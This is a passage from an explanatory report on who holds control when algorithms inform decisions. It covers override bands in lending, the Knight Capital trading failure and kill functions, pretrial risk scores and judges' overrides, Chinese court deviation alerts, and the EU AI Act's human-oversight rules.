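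Later checks need information that doesn't come from the order. The nurse's scanner could show what it has and hasn't checked, for example "These pills match the order. The dose has not been checked." Better still, it could compare the dose with the normal range for the patient's age and weight. Either a message like this or a dose warning would have made it easier for the nurse in San Francisco, who already suspected a problem, to interrupt the head nurse.

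PSNet recommends grading alerts by severity and interrupting clinicians only for the serious ones. The warning about the 38-fold overdose would then have looked different from the dozens of trivial ones that day. Designers should also watch clinicians use the screens before a hospital depends on them. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), Wachter describes meeting the Boeing engineers who designed the 777's cockpit. The engineers sat behind pilots and watched them test it for thousands of hours. Medical software rarely gets comparable testing. The masking episode at the Mayo Clinic suggests that hospitals would need to repeat such tests when their practices change, as well as when the software does.

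In an insurance review, the patient and the treating doctor are the people most likely to misunderstand where the review stands. To the patient, a stay approved until Thursday looks the same as one approved for a month. A notice could read: "Your coverage runs until Thursday. A reviewer will decide by Wednesday whether to extend it. Your doctor can send new test results until then." It should also give the discharge date the software predicted, so that the doctor can explain why this patient is recovering more slowly than most.

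A physician deciding whether to deny coverage is better off not seeing the discharge date that nH Predict estimates. Asking reviewers to form their own view first may not be enough, since clinicians in the heart-sound study gave up correct answers after seeing that the AI disagreed. UnitedHealth says its physicians already decide without relying on nH Predict. If so, the company would lose nothing by hiding the estimate from them, and its statement would be much easier to check.

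## Who holds control in lending and trading?

A lender, like a health insurer, can turn a prediction into a decision by attaching a rule to it. The prediction is usually a credit score, which estimates how likely a borrower is to repay, and the rule is a cutoff.

### How a score becomes a gate

The cutoff depends on how much the lender could gain or lose. If a loan earns *g* when the borrower repays and loses *L* when they default, lending pays on average if the chance of default is below *g*/(*g* + *L*). With a gain of $10 and a loss of $60 per $100 lent, the cutoff is 10/70, or about 14%.

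Lenders often set two cutoffs and send the applications in between to a person, as in this invented example.

| Score | What the system does | Who can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| 660 or more | Approves the loan | The loan officer can refuse it by giving a reason |
| 600 to 659 | Holds the application | The loan officer decides |
| Below 600 | Refuses the loan | A credit manager can approve it; the loan officer can only ask |

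The same officer therefore has full control over one application and none over the next. Human judgment may also play a smaller part in the middle band than it appears to. The EU's top court has ruled that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

Approving an applicant who scores below the cutoff is a low-side override. The loan officer thinks the borrower is safer than the score suggests, perhaps because their missed payments all date from a stay in hospital. Refusing an applicant who scores above the cutoff is a high-side override, which might make sense if the applicant's employer has just announced it is closing.

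Lenders have good reason to track both low-side overrides, where an officer approves an applicant below the model's cutoff, and high-side overrides, where an officer rejects one above it. Only low-side overrides show whether the officer was right, because a high-side override leaves no loan to observe. Suppose officers approve 200 loans below the cutoff, the model predicts that 20% will default, and 12% do. The officers probably picked better borrowers than the model predicted, but it is less clear that the loans made money, because with only 200 loans the true default rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 17%. To check high-side overrides, a lender could approve a small random share of the applications officers wanted to reject and accept some extra defaults.

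Overrides can also bring back discrimination that the model had avoided. Suppose officers approve 15% of men who score just below the cutoff, but only 5% of women with the same scores. Each approval may have a sincere reason on file, so someone reading the files one by one would find nothing wrong. To detect the disparity, the lender has to compare override rates between groups with similar scores, including the applications that officers did not override.

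### An experiment with a slider

Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, tested what happens when lenders can easily adjust a model's recommendations. The lenders were suppliers that sold to businesses on credit. They subscribed to Credit2B, a platform whose neural network gave each customer a score and a recommended credit limit. According to the 2019 working paper, *Machine + Man*, the researchers randomly gave about half of 428 suppliers a slider for moving the limit up or down, with instructions to use it for "your expertise and private information". The others saw the recommendation as a fixed number.

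Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the model by 18% more than the control group did. They made many small cuts in lending and fewer but larger increases, without lending more overall. Their payment defaults then fell by 13% more, though this measured only the share of current debt that became up to 30 days late. The probability of a debt going to a collection agency also fell by more.

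In the working paper, suppliers given discretion through the slider had worse payment results on customers that many suppliers were competing for, but their total orders grew much faster than the control group's. They may have knowingly taken more risk to win sales. If so, a review that counted only late payments would treat some sensible overrides as mistakes, because the model predicted payment while the suppliers were also trying to make sales.

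Andrew Sutherland (2020), replying in *Technology is changing lending*, doubts that the slider gave suppliers much discretion they didn't already have. The control group could also depart from the model, and before the experiment the average loan differed from the recommendation by more than 50%. The slider and the messages promoting it may simply have reminded people that they could disagree. Sutherland also notes that the adjustments were nearly three times as large for new customers as for longstanding ones, which is odd if suppliers were using knowledge built up over years. Costello and colleagues answer that suppliers research new customers closely, while the model has little data on them.

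Both explanations may be partly right. Some suppliers had to follow the recommendation strictly, and others needed a senior manager's approval to depart from it. Most used the platform's credit report to document each loan. Moving the slider changed the figure in the report, so the paperwork still matched the loan. The slider may have given these suppliers a way to depart from the recommendation, and for the rest it made an existing override easier to see. The random assignment supports the average effect in either case, though over only two months of results. The findings for particular kinds of customer are less certain. The working paper reports a clear increase in departures only for private companies, while Sutherland notes that they appear larger for public ones.

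The platform did not save the slider's movements, so the researchers had to infer them from the amounts lent. A bank that copied this design would get the benefits of discretion but struggle to check who used it well, or whether some groups of borrowers got upward adjustments more often.

### Where human judgement helps

The German research institute HIIG considers human judgement indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases, which is the usual argument for referring a middle band of applications to people. *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car loans, casts some doubt on this. Algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriting and had 6.8% lower default rates. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the human underwriters did worse on risky and complex ones. The experiment compared human underwriting with algorithmic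 underwriting, so it doesn't show how well people would correct an algorithm's decisions.

A small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, had people make its loan decisions until 2020, had AI make them from 2021, and put loan officers back in charge in mid-2023, with AI recommendations to help them, according to slides for *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026). *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses this lender's records and finds that officers add more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when the decision uses more soft information, such as impressions of the owner that don't fit into a form. They add less when their own interests conflict with the lender's. In the car-loan experiment, the human underwriters' disadvantage was also larger at thresholds where such conflicts were likely.

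How a lender introduces the AI may matter too. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. Such general encouragement probably works best for officers who know something about the borrower that the model doesn't.

### Biased recommendations

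The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the hiring and lending experiment in which a fair AI was no more persuasive than an unfair one. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. In the simulated loan, each applicant received 100 units of play money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. In the simulated job, the applicants added up numbers for five minutes.

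The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models left both out. Then 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources, each made 12 choices between two applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair model and a third had a generic one. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

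Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men and discriminated against Italians. They did so even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

Automation bias is an unlikely explanation, because the professionals often disagreed with the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following it. Frequent overrides therefore don't protect against a biased system. If people reject recommendations for reasons unrelated to the bias, the ones they accept still push the results in the biased direction. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices as much with an AI as without one.

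A game with a few euros at stake omits many of the pressures of real decisions, including the fear of a discrimination claim. The follow-up interviews covered only 13 volunteers, who thought they could judge "soft" qualities better than an AI. They also said they rarely learned whether a decision had been right and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. The researchers' fuller report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends providing that guidance, letting users justify their overrides, and giving them data on their own performance and biases.

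### What bank regulators say about overrides

US bank regulators offer little guidance on overrides. In April 2026, three agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from wrong or misused models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) never mentions overrides. It covers "overlays" and adjustments to a model's output, but not a loan officer who approves an application that the model would refuse. It calls for critical review by independent experts with enough standing to change the model. Such a review could catch a bad cutoff but not a badly used override.

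The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, and it mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its definition of a model also leaves out simple rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it. A bank might argue that this exempts a rule such as "refuse below 600", even though that rule is what makes a low score block a loan. Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act on unsafe practices or broken laws.

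The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the agency that supervises national banks, also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The bulletin said the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including the kinds of AI the new guidance excludes.

Under the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's model-risk principles, banks should document and review "post-model adjustments", which include model overrides. The principles have been in effect since May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. They mainly address correcting a model's known weaknesses, and don't cover when a loan officer should disagree with a model about an individual borrower.

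Two Gulf regulators are more specific. The Central Bank of Bahrain requires banks to say who may override a rating based on expert judgement, in what situations and to what extent. For ratings from a model, banks must name the people who approve overrides and track how overridden cases perform. The United Arab Emirates' central bank, the CBUAE, requires a justification and approval for each override, and wants the model's developers to work out whether a weakness in the model caused it. A bank's risk managers must also review a business unit's overrides before they take effect. If a bank applies this review to every loan, its officers can't override alone, so a rule that appears to require only a reason works as a hard stop.

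The Bahraini requirement to track performance separately seems the most useful of these, and it takes little effort. NETSOL Technologies' *Model risk management has to cover the human in the loop* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, describes a hypothetical underwriter who approves a middle-band loan that ends up in collections nine months later. The lender can look up which version of the model it used, but its only record of the override is a note. One bad loan doesn't show that the underwriter was wrong, and the lender can't tell from the note whether the underwriter's other overrides did better.

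### Who may stop a trading algorithm?

Nobody can approve each order from an algorithm that sends thousands a minute, so people control it mostly by setting limits in advance and keeping the power to stop it.

The US market-access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like errors or duplicates. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception that lets another registered broker take over some checks by contract. A hedge fund that trades through a broker's connection can't raise its own limit, even for an urgent trade.

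Since 2018, the EU has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues they use. Compliance staff must at all times have access to the kill function or be able to reach somebody who does. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.

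Cancelling orders waiting at an exchange doesn't reverse completed trades. It also may not stop the algorithm from sending new orders a moment later, so the firm needs a way to shut off the algorithm itself.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders into the market and ultimately lost more than $460 million, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

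Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Before the launch of a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, Knight wrote new code for the router. A marker on each eligible order would activate this code. The same marker had once activated Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked.

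The same marker now triggered a different function on seven servers but still triggered Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg had once counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere without retesting Power Peg. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders and kept sending them after customers' orders were complete.

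Knight had several chances to notice.

| Warning or control | What it could have revealed | Why the orders continued |
|---|---|---|
| 97 automatic emails, from about 8:01 until the market opened | An error labelled "Power Peg disabled" | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |
| Another part of the order system | That the customers' orders were already complete | This information did not reach the router |
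| A $2 million limit on the account that collected the trades | That the account was far over its limit | The limit could not block orders |
| The risk monitor | Large positions, which senior staff saw at the opening | It sent no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind under the load |

While the orders went out, Knight relied mainly on its technology team to find the fault on the live system. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, apparently expecting this to restore a working system. Returning to the previous version is often safe, but the marked orders were still arriving, and they now activated Power Peg on those seven servers too. The problem got worse because all eight servers were now in the faulty state.

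In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with unwanted positions totaling about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit on the account. It later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market-access rule.

The SEC points out that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented this. So could a limit that blocked orders automatically, which Knight already had for some strategies of one trading group. But the staff also needed to know when to disconnect the router, and Knight had no procedure for that. They could see the positions growing but could not quickly tell where they came from, whereas the Citigroup trader ten years later knew which order to cancel.

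Disconnecting a healthy router also does harm, because customers' orders go unfilled. But Knight's eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. If an unnecessary five-minute halt had cost a hypothetical $1 million, disconnecting would have been worthwhile once the chance of a runaway router passed about 2%, a level of suspicion the staff could have reached without understanding the fault.

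### What loan officers and trading desks need to know

In both settings, people need to know what an action will do before they take it. "Refuse" on a lender's screen could mean that the model advises refusal, that the system will refuse at the end of the day unless somebody objects, or that the applicant has already received a refusal letter. An officer who mistakes advice for a final decision may tell the applicant that nothing can be done. The applicant then goes to another bank, and nobody uses the override that was available. An officer can also make the opposite mistake and promise to reconsider a case that only the credit manager can reopen.

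Two short messages would distinguish these cases. The first would read, "The model recommends refusal. Nothing has been sent to the applicant, and you can approve this loan if you give a reason." The second would read, "The system refused this loan at 14:05 and has sent the letter. Only the credit manager can reopen it."

A trading desk needs the equivalent for stopping things. One firm's list might look like this:

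| Action | Who can take it | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one algorithm | The trader who runs it | Its orders already waiting at exchanges |
| Cancel all waiting orders | The head of the desk, or compliance | Algorithms that may send new orders |
| Disconnect the router | Any engineer on duty | Orders already at exchanges, and positions the firm has already taken |

Knight needed the third action. It makes sense to let more people stop a system than restart it, since a restart can repeat the original damage. The list should also include when to act, because an engineer who is allowed to disconnect the router may still hesitate to cut off every customer on a suspicion. One rule could be "If the router is sending more shares than customers ordered, disconnect it first and look for the cause afterwards." The technicians could then have tried their fix without sending orders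 to the market.

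## Who holds control in courts?

Many US judges use risk scores when they decide, shortly after an arrest, whether a defendant can go home before trial and whether they must first put up money. A pretrial risk tool estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again, and local rules turn that estimate into a recommendation. The judge has the final say, but the rules can make one decision take more work than the other.

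### From a score to a gate

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions use. The PSA applies the same formula everywhere to the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Each jurisdiction then uses its own "Decision Making Framework" to convert these scores into advice on release, bail and monitoring, so a defendant with the same scores could get a recommendation of release in one county and cash bail in the next.

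The law can make a tool's recommendation harder for judges to depart from. Kentucky's House Bill 463, passed in 2011, made release without money bail the default for defendants whom the state's tool rated as low or moderate risk. Judges who wanted to require money bail had to give a reason, a soft stop that did not apply when they followed the default.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score by comparing Kentucky cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that judges changed their decisions even though the predictions had not changed. Albright suggests that a recommendation shields judges from some of the blame for mistakes, because if a released defendant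 commits a crime, the judge can say that they followed official advice.

Judges also cite scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which is based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts. Interviews can't show how common this is. But a judge who mentions the score only when it supports detention is still making the decision, even if the court record suggests otherwise.

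### Kentucky's written reasons

Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), studied what happened after Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory. The share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020), with a larger effect for those rated low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of this increase had disappeared, which Stevenson attributes to judges returning to their old habits.

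The judges may have had good reasons to override the tool, such as learning which defendants it misjudged, but having to give a reason deterred them only briefly. Polish job counsellors, who also had to give reasons, rarely overrode their system. The counsellors may have been more reluctant because they feared their supervisors, whereas a judge usually has no manager who can object to an individual bail decision.

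Some judges do answer to voters, though. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Public pressure made judges agree with the algorithm more often, but pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so their decisions apparently did not improve.

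### Comparing judges' overrides with the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, tests whether judges in a large mid-Atlantic city improve decisions by overriding an algorithm. It reports that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and 10% did better.

The study compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because releasing more people usually means releasing riskier ones, and comparing overall misconduct rates would be unfair to lenient judges. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the benchmark is the misconduct rate that would have resulted from releasing the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm but ranks defendants by risk in the same way matches the benchmark.

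Judges detained some defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved if freed. To estimate this, the researchers relied on the court's roughly random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose one judge releases 70% of defendants with low scores, and 10% of those released commit misconduct. For judges who release 80% and 90%, the misconduct rates are 11% and 12%. Extending the line suggests a rate of 13% if a judge released all low-scoring defendants.

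In the 2023 working paper, overrides raised misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on file. They also had similar experience and political affiliations, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent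 offence while on release.

Inconsistency is a problem elsewhere too. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did, presumably because it copied their general approach without their day-to-day variation.

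### Two randomised trials

Researchers at Harvard and elsewhere have tested the PSA by randomly choosing the cases in which judges could see it. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner decided at a hearing. In the Utah trial, judges decided from paper files, before either side had a chance to speak. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data from Dane County in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), and Imai and colleagues analysed the Utah trial. The table shows the share of all cases in which the decision differed from the tool's recommendation.

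| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases analysed | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Cash bail against a recommendation to release, tool hidden | 9.4% | 52.7% |
| Cash bail against a recommendation to release, tool shown | 7.4% | 46.1% |
| Release against a stricter recommendation, tool hidden | 20.7% | 5.0% |
| Release against a stricter recommendation, tool shown | 17.1% | 5.6% |

The tool was stricter than the judge in Dane County and much more lenient than the judges in Utah. When Utah judges couldn't see its recommendations, they set cash bail for about 80% of the defendants it would have released, compared with 72% when they could. Banning overrides would have raised the share of cases with cash bail from about 25% to 37% in Dane County and lowered it from about 82% to at most 34% in Utah.

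In Dane County, showing commissioners the tool increased their agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly improve their accuracy. If the tool had decided alone, it would have set cash bail for more people who didn't need it. The final evaluation, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found no significant effect on new crime, court attendance, days in jail or racial fairness. Among defendants whose commissioner had the tool, 28% committed or were accused of new offences before their cases ended, compared with 27% of the others.

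Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations: the scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, and bail itself did little to change behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another. For the other 95%, even a perfect prediction could not have helped the commissioner prevent misbehaviour by setting bail.

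### Should courts curb overrides?

If 90% of judges make things worse when they override, that is a possible reason to stop them from doing so, but the figure depends on estimates of how defendants who stayed in jail would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several methods, including one that extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated a range for the remaining defendants. The finding therefore doesn't seem to depend on one method of extrapolation, though it still requires the comparison between judges to be fair.

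Another objection is that judges may care about things the algorithm doesn't predict. For example, they might accept more missed court dates to prevent a few violent crimes. But the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crimes, or weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. A judge might also release a riskier defendant because the defendant would lose their job if detained. That would be a mistake by the study's measure, but also under that city's law, which requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge might also detain people to win an election, but that would not be a good reason to give judges more discretion.

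The objection has more force when the question is how many people to detain, because the study holds each judge's release rate fixed. A risk score also estimates only what a defendant would do if released, without showing whether bail would change it. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four groups:

- "Safe" defendants would not be rearrested under either decision.
- "Preventable" cases would be rearrested only if released without bail.
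- "Backlash" cases would be rearrested only if the judge set cash bail.
- "Hopeless" cases would be rearrested either way.

A perfect risk score would give the last group the same high score as the preventable cases, although bail prevents no crime in the last group. It would also give backlash cases the same low score as safe ones. Whether the Utah judges did better with the tool depends on how much harm one assigns to cash bail, especially unnecessary bail. The more harm one assigns to it, the stronger the case for showing judges the tool.

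In Dane County, whether the commissioner's decisions were preferable to the tool's depends on how bad an unnecessary cash bail is compared with a missed court date or a violent crime, and statistics can't determine that. According to the 2024 version of Ben-Michael and colleagues' paper, the commissioner's decisions were preferable if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. For violent crime, the threshold was only 0.35, because the tool would have required bail from so many people who would not have committed one.

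The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm are another reason not to ban overrides. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching the other judges to use the same kinds of information, and constraining the least skilled if that doesn't work. But courts would struggle to identify the least skilled judges. If a judge releases 1,000 defendants and 16% commit misconduct, chance could plausibly move that figure by about 2.3 percentage points either way, which is nearly as large as the average gap between the judges and the algorithm.

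*What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) reports a Data Collaborative for Justice finding that New York City judges do not follow release recommendations and are not consistent across races. Courts could respond by comparing each judge's overrides for similar defendants of different races, and by giving judges regular feedback on how released defendants behaved. Closer limits on overrides might well reduce misconduct in the mid-Atlantic city, but in Dane County they would probably have led to more unnecessary bail. A court should therefore test its own tool with its own judges before making the tool harder to override.

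### China's deviation warnings

Some Chinese courts use software that compares a draft judgment with earlier cases and warns if the draft differs too much. The official reason, given in a 2017 report on court technology, *中国法院信息化发展报告*, is that one judge can know only a limited number of cases and so can't easily ensure that similar cases get similar judgments. The inconsistency among American judges suggests that this is a real problem.

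Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, draws on fieldwork and documents to describe how the process works:

1. The judge must search for similar cases, which an algorithm selects, before ruling. Court authorities often define what counts as similar.
2. The software compares the draft judgment with earlier rulings or administrative guidelines. If it deviates, an alert appears, and some platforms also suggest a correction.
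3. A judge who wants to keep the draft must justify the deviation to the court's leadership before proceeding.

Formally, this may only require the judge to give a reason, but the reason goes to the judge's superiors, so the requirement could work much like a hard stop. Luo says the alerts discourage nuanced reasoning, and quotes a provincial high court describing a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Luo gives no figures for how often alerts appear or how often judges change their drafts, so it is hard to tell how strong the effect is.

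The warning can also go to another court. Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems* describes a platform in Yibin that flags the kinds of cases each court has chosen in advance. The platform warns a higher-ranked court, where a person looks at the case and, if necessary, guides the lower court. If the losing side later appeals to that higher court, the court may be reviewing a decision it helped to shape.

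A consistency check could leave more control with the judge by alerting only the judge, who would then either change the draft or explain the difference in the published judgment. The parties could read that explanation and challenge it on appeal, which they can't easily do with a private conversation between a judge and the court's leadership.

Some Chinese courts are also experimenting with software that drafts entire judgments, including the verdict. Judges in one Jiangsu court told Luo that their platform offered "multiple-choice justice" and left them little room to add their own views before finalising a judgment. If a judge starts from the software's verdict, a deviation warning may have nothing to flag.

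### The Basque partner-violence tool

In the Basque Country, it is unclear how much weight judges should give to scores from the EPV-R, a tool that estimates how likely a person is to commit severe violence against their partner. It was developed for police officers, but courts have also received its results since 2010. According to *Judging the algorithm* (2022), judges get too little training in the tool, and its output influences their decisions on protective measures. Defenders of the tool object that its critics have generalised from one professional's account.

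Police and judges use the score for different decisions. A police officer may need to decide how closely to protect someone tonight, while a judge may be considering an order that restricts the accused for months. A high score could justify an urgent patrol but be weak evidence for a long restriction. Because the score looks the same in both settings, a judge could easily treat a police screening result as an expert's opinion on the case.

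A short note beside the score would help if it stated what the police used the score for, which answers raised it, and whether the judge has to explain a conclusion that differs from the score. Low scores need the same note, because a judge who treats one as proof of safety may leave a victim without protection.

### Rules that reserve decisions to judges

Some courts are responding to AI by stating that only judges may decide cases. The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026*, published for comment in June 2026, would give judges exclusive authority over "matters of law, fact and justice". AI output on a verdict or sentence would be advisory, and the judge would have to evaluate it independently.

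The draft would also prohibit risk scores for any purpose in court, including bail, so Indian courts could not use a tool like the PSA. Another clause would prohibit continuous monitoring of judges unless a law specifically authorises it, which might rule out Chinese-style deviation warnings. The Gujarat High Court's policy goes further in some respects. According to Free Press Journal's *Using AI In The Courts*, it bars AI from legal reasoning, drafting judgments, and bail and sentencing decisions.

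The Indian draft is much more permissive about preparatory work. It allows AI to do legal research and summarise documents, subject to approval and checking by a nominated officer. Courts would have to presume in favour of responsible AI adoption and record their reasons for refusing a tool. Anyone using an AI output must take reasonable care to verify it, but can skip verification by recording a reason in writing. The draft sets no standard for that reason, so it could be as uninformative as the stock reasons that hospital prescribers pick to dismiss alerts.

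Suppose an AI tool condenses a 400-page bail file to one page and leaves out that the main witness has withdrawn their statement. An officer checks every sentence of the summary against the file and finds them all true, but doesn't notice the omission, which is much harder to catch than a false statement. The judge reads the summary, thinks carefully and refuses bail. A human has made the decision, and someone has verified the AI's output, but the judge never saw the fact that might have changed the result.

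One remedy is to let the prosecution and defence read the summary before the judge does and add anything important that is missing. They know the case and have a strong incentive to find omissions. This would take time, so it may be impractical for the first bail decision after an arrest. In that case, the judge could at least read the key documents, such as the police statement and the defendant's application, in full.

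Orders drafted by AI raise a similar problem. The Indian draft doesn't list judgment-writing among the permitted uses, but the list is illustrative, and courts can give written approval for other uses. A judge who receives a finished order refusing bail can agree to it just by signing. LiveLaw's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary* calls for "genuine critical engagement" instead of a rubber stamp, but the signed order would look the same either way.

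Judges could record their decision and main reasons before the software drafts anything. Deciding first did not help the clinicians who judged heart sounds, so it may not make judges more accurate. But the record would be evidence that they decided before seeing the software's draft.

### Knowing whose decision to contest

A judge using a tool needs to know whether a recommendation is only advice or a default that takes effort to reject. Under a rule like Kentucky's, a judge can require money bail from a high-risk defendant without giving a reason, but must give one for a moderate-risk defendant. If an updated criminal record changes the defendant's risk category, the same bail decision may then need an explanation. The screen should therefore display "Release is the default for this defendant. You must give a reason to require bail", and show when the default has changed.

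A missing score needs a label, just as the missing kidney result does in the prescribing software. Utah's software could not produce a PSA for people whose out-of-state records it couldn't read. A label such as "No score: records from another state could not be read" would stop a judge from taking the missing score as a good sign.

The clerk needs to know whether a document is ready to send. An AI-drafted order, an order the judge has approved and an order awaiting a superior's comments can all look finished. If the clerk sends the wrong one, a defendant may stay in jail under an order that no judge has made. A label such as "AI draft, not read by a judge" should stay on the document until the judge signs it, and the software should block its release until then. A hard stop works well here because a clerk has no legitimate reason to issue an unsigned order, and the judge can release it by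 signing.

The lawyer arrives later and has to work out where the decision went wrong. Take a defendant who must pay $500 to go home:

| What went wrong | Whose decision it was | What the lawyer can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The tool counted a conviction that belongs to someone else | Whoever supplied or matched the record | A corrected record and a new score |
| The scores are right, but the county's framework recommends bail for them | The officials who set the framework | A departure by the judge in this case, and a change to the framework for later ones |
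| The tool recommended release, but the judge required bail | The judge | A review of the judge's reasons |
| The AI summary left out a letter from the defendant's employer | The judge, who relied on a summary that an officer had checked | A new decision based on the full file |

In the second case, correcting the criminal record would achieve nothing. In the third, a lawyer who attacks the algorithm is contesting the wrong decision, because the tool's recommendation favoured the defendant. The lawyer can tell these cases apart only if the court discloses the scores, the facts behind them and the recommendation. In Dane County, the prosecution and defence could see the tool's output whenever the commissioner could. Utah's judges made the first decision without hearing from a lawyer, so a defence lawyer there would have to reconstruct that decision from the record.

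Even with that information, the lawyer may not know what standard a reviewing judge will apply. *Judging Risk*, a study of how judges use risk assessment, notes that criminal justice lacks detailed rules on this. But the bail order can at least show who decided what: "The tool recommended release. The judge required $500 because the defendant missed two court dates last year." The lawyer then knows to challenge the judge's reason and can start by checking whether the defendant missed those dates.

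## What does the law require of human control?

A lawyer contesting a decision has to know who made it, and several general laws also depend on the answer. Data protection rules in the EU, the UK and California give people certain rights only if software made the decision without real human involvement. The EU's AI Act regulates risky systems whether or not a person approves the final decision. Both kinds of law apply alongside narrower rules for hospitals, markets and courts.

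### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software that scores people for credit, ranks job applicants or helps judges research and apply the law. Most clinical AI tools will probably qualify too, according to Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can:

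- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

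Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires override powers only for the people assigned to oversee a system, and only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The hospital chooses who those people are. If it names the pharmacist and not the doctor, the prescribing software could refuse the doctor's twice-daily order and still comply. The hospital would have a much weaker case if nobody on duty at night could release the order.

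Article 14's only requirement on automation bias is that overseers be able to remain aware of it, and people can know about a bias and still show it. The article doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch, so a hospital could train its doctors on automation bias every year and never find out whether the training helps them catch more.

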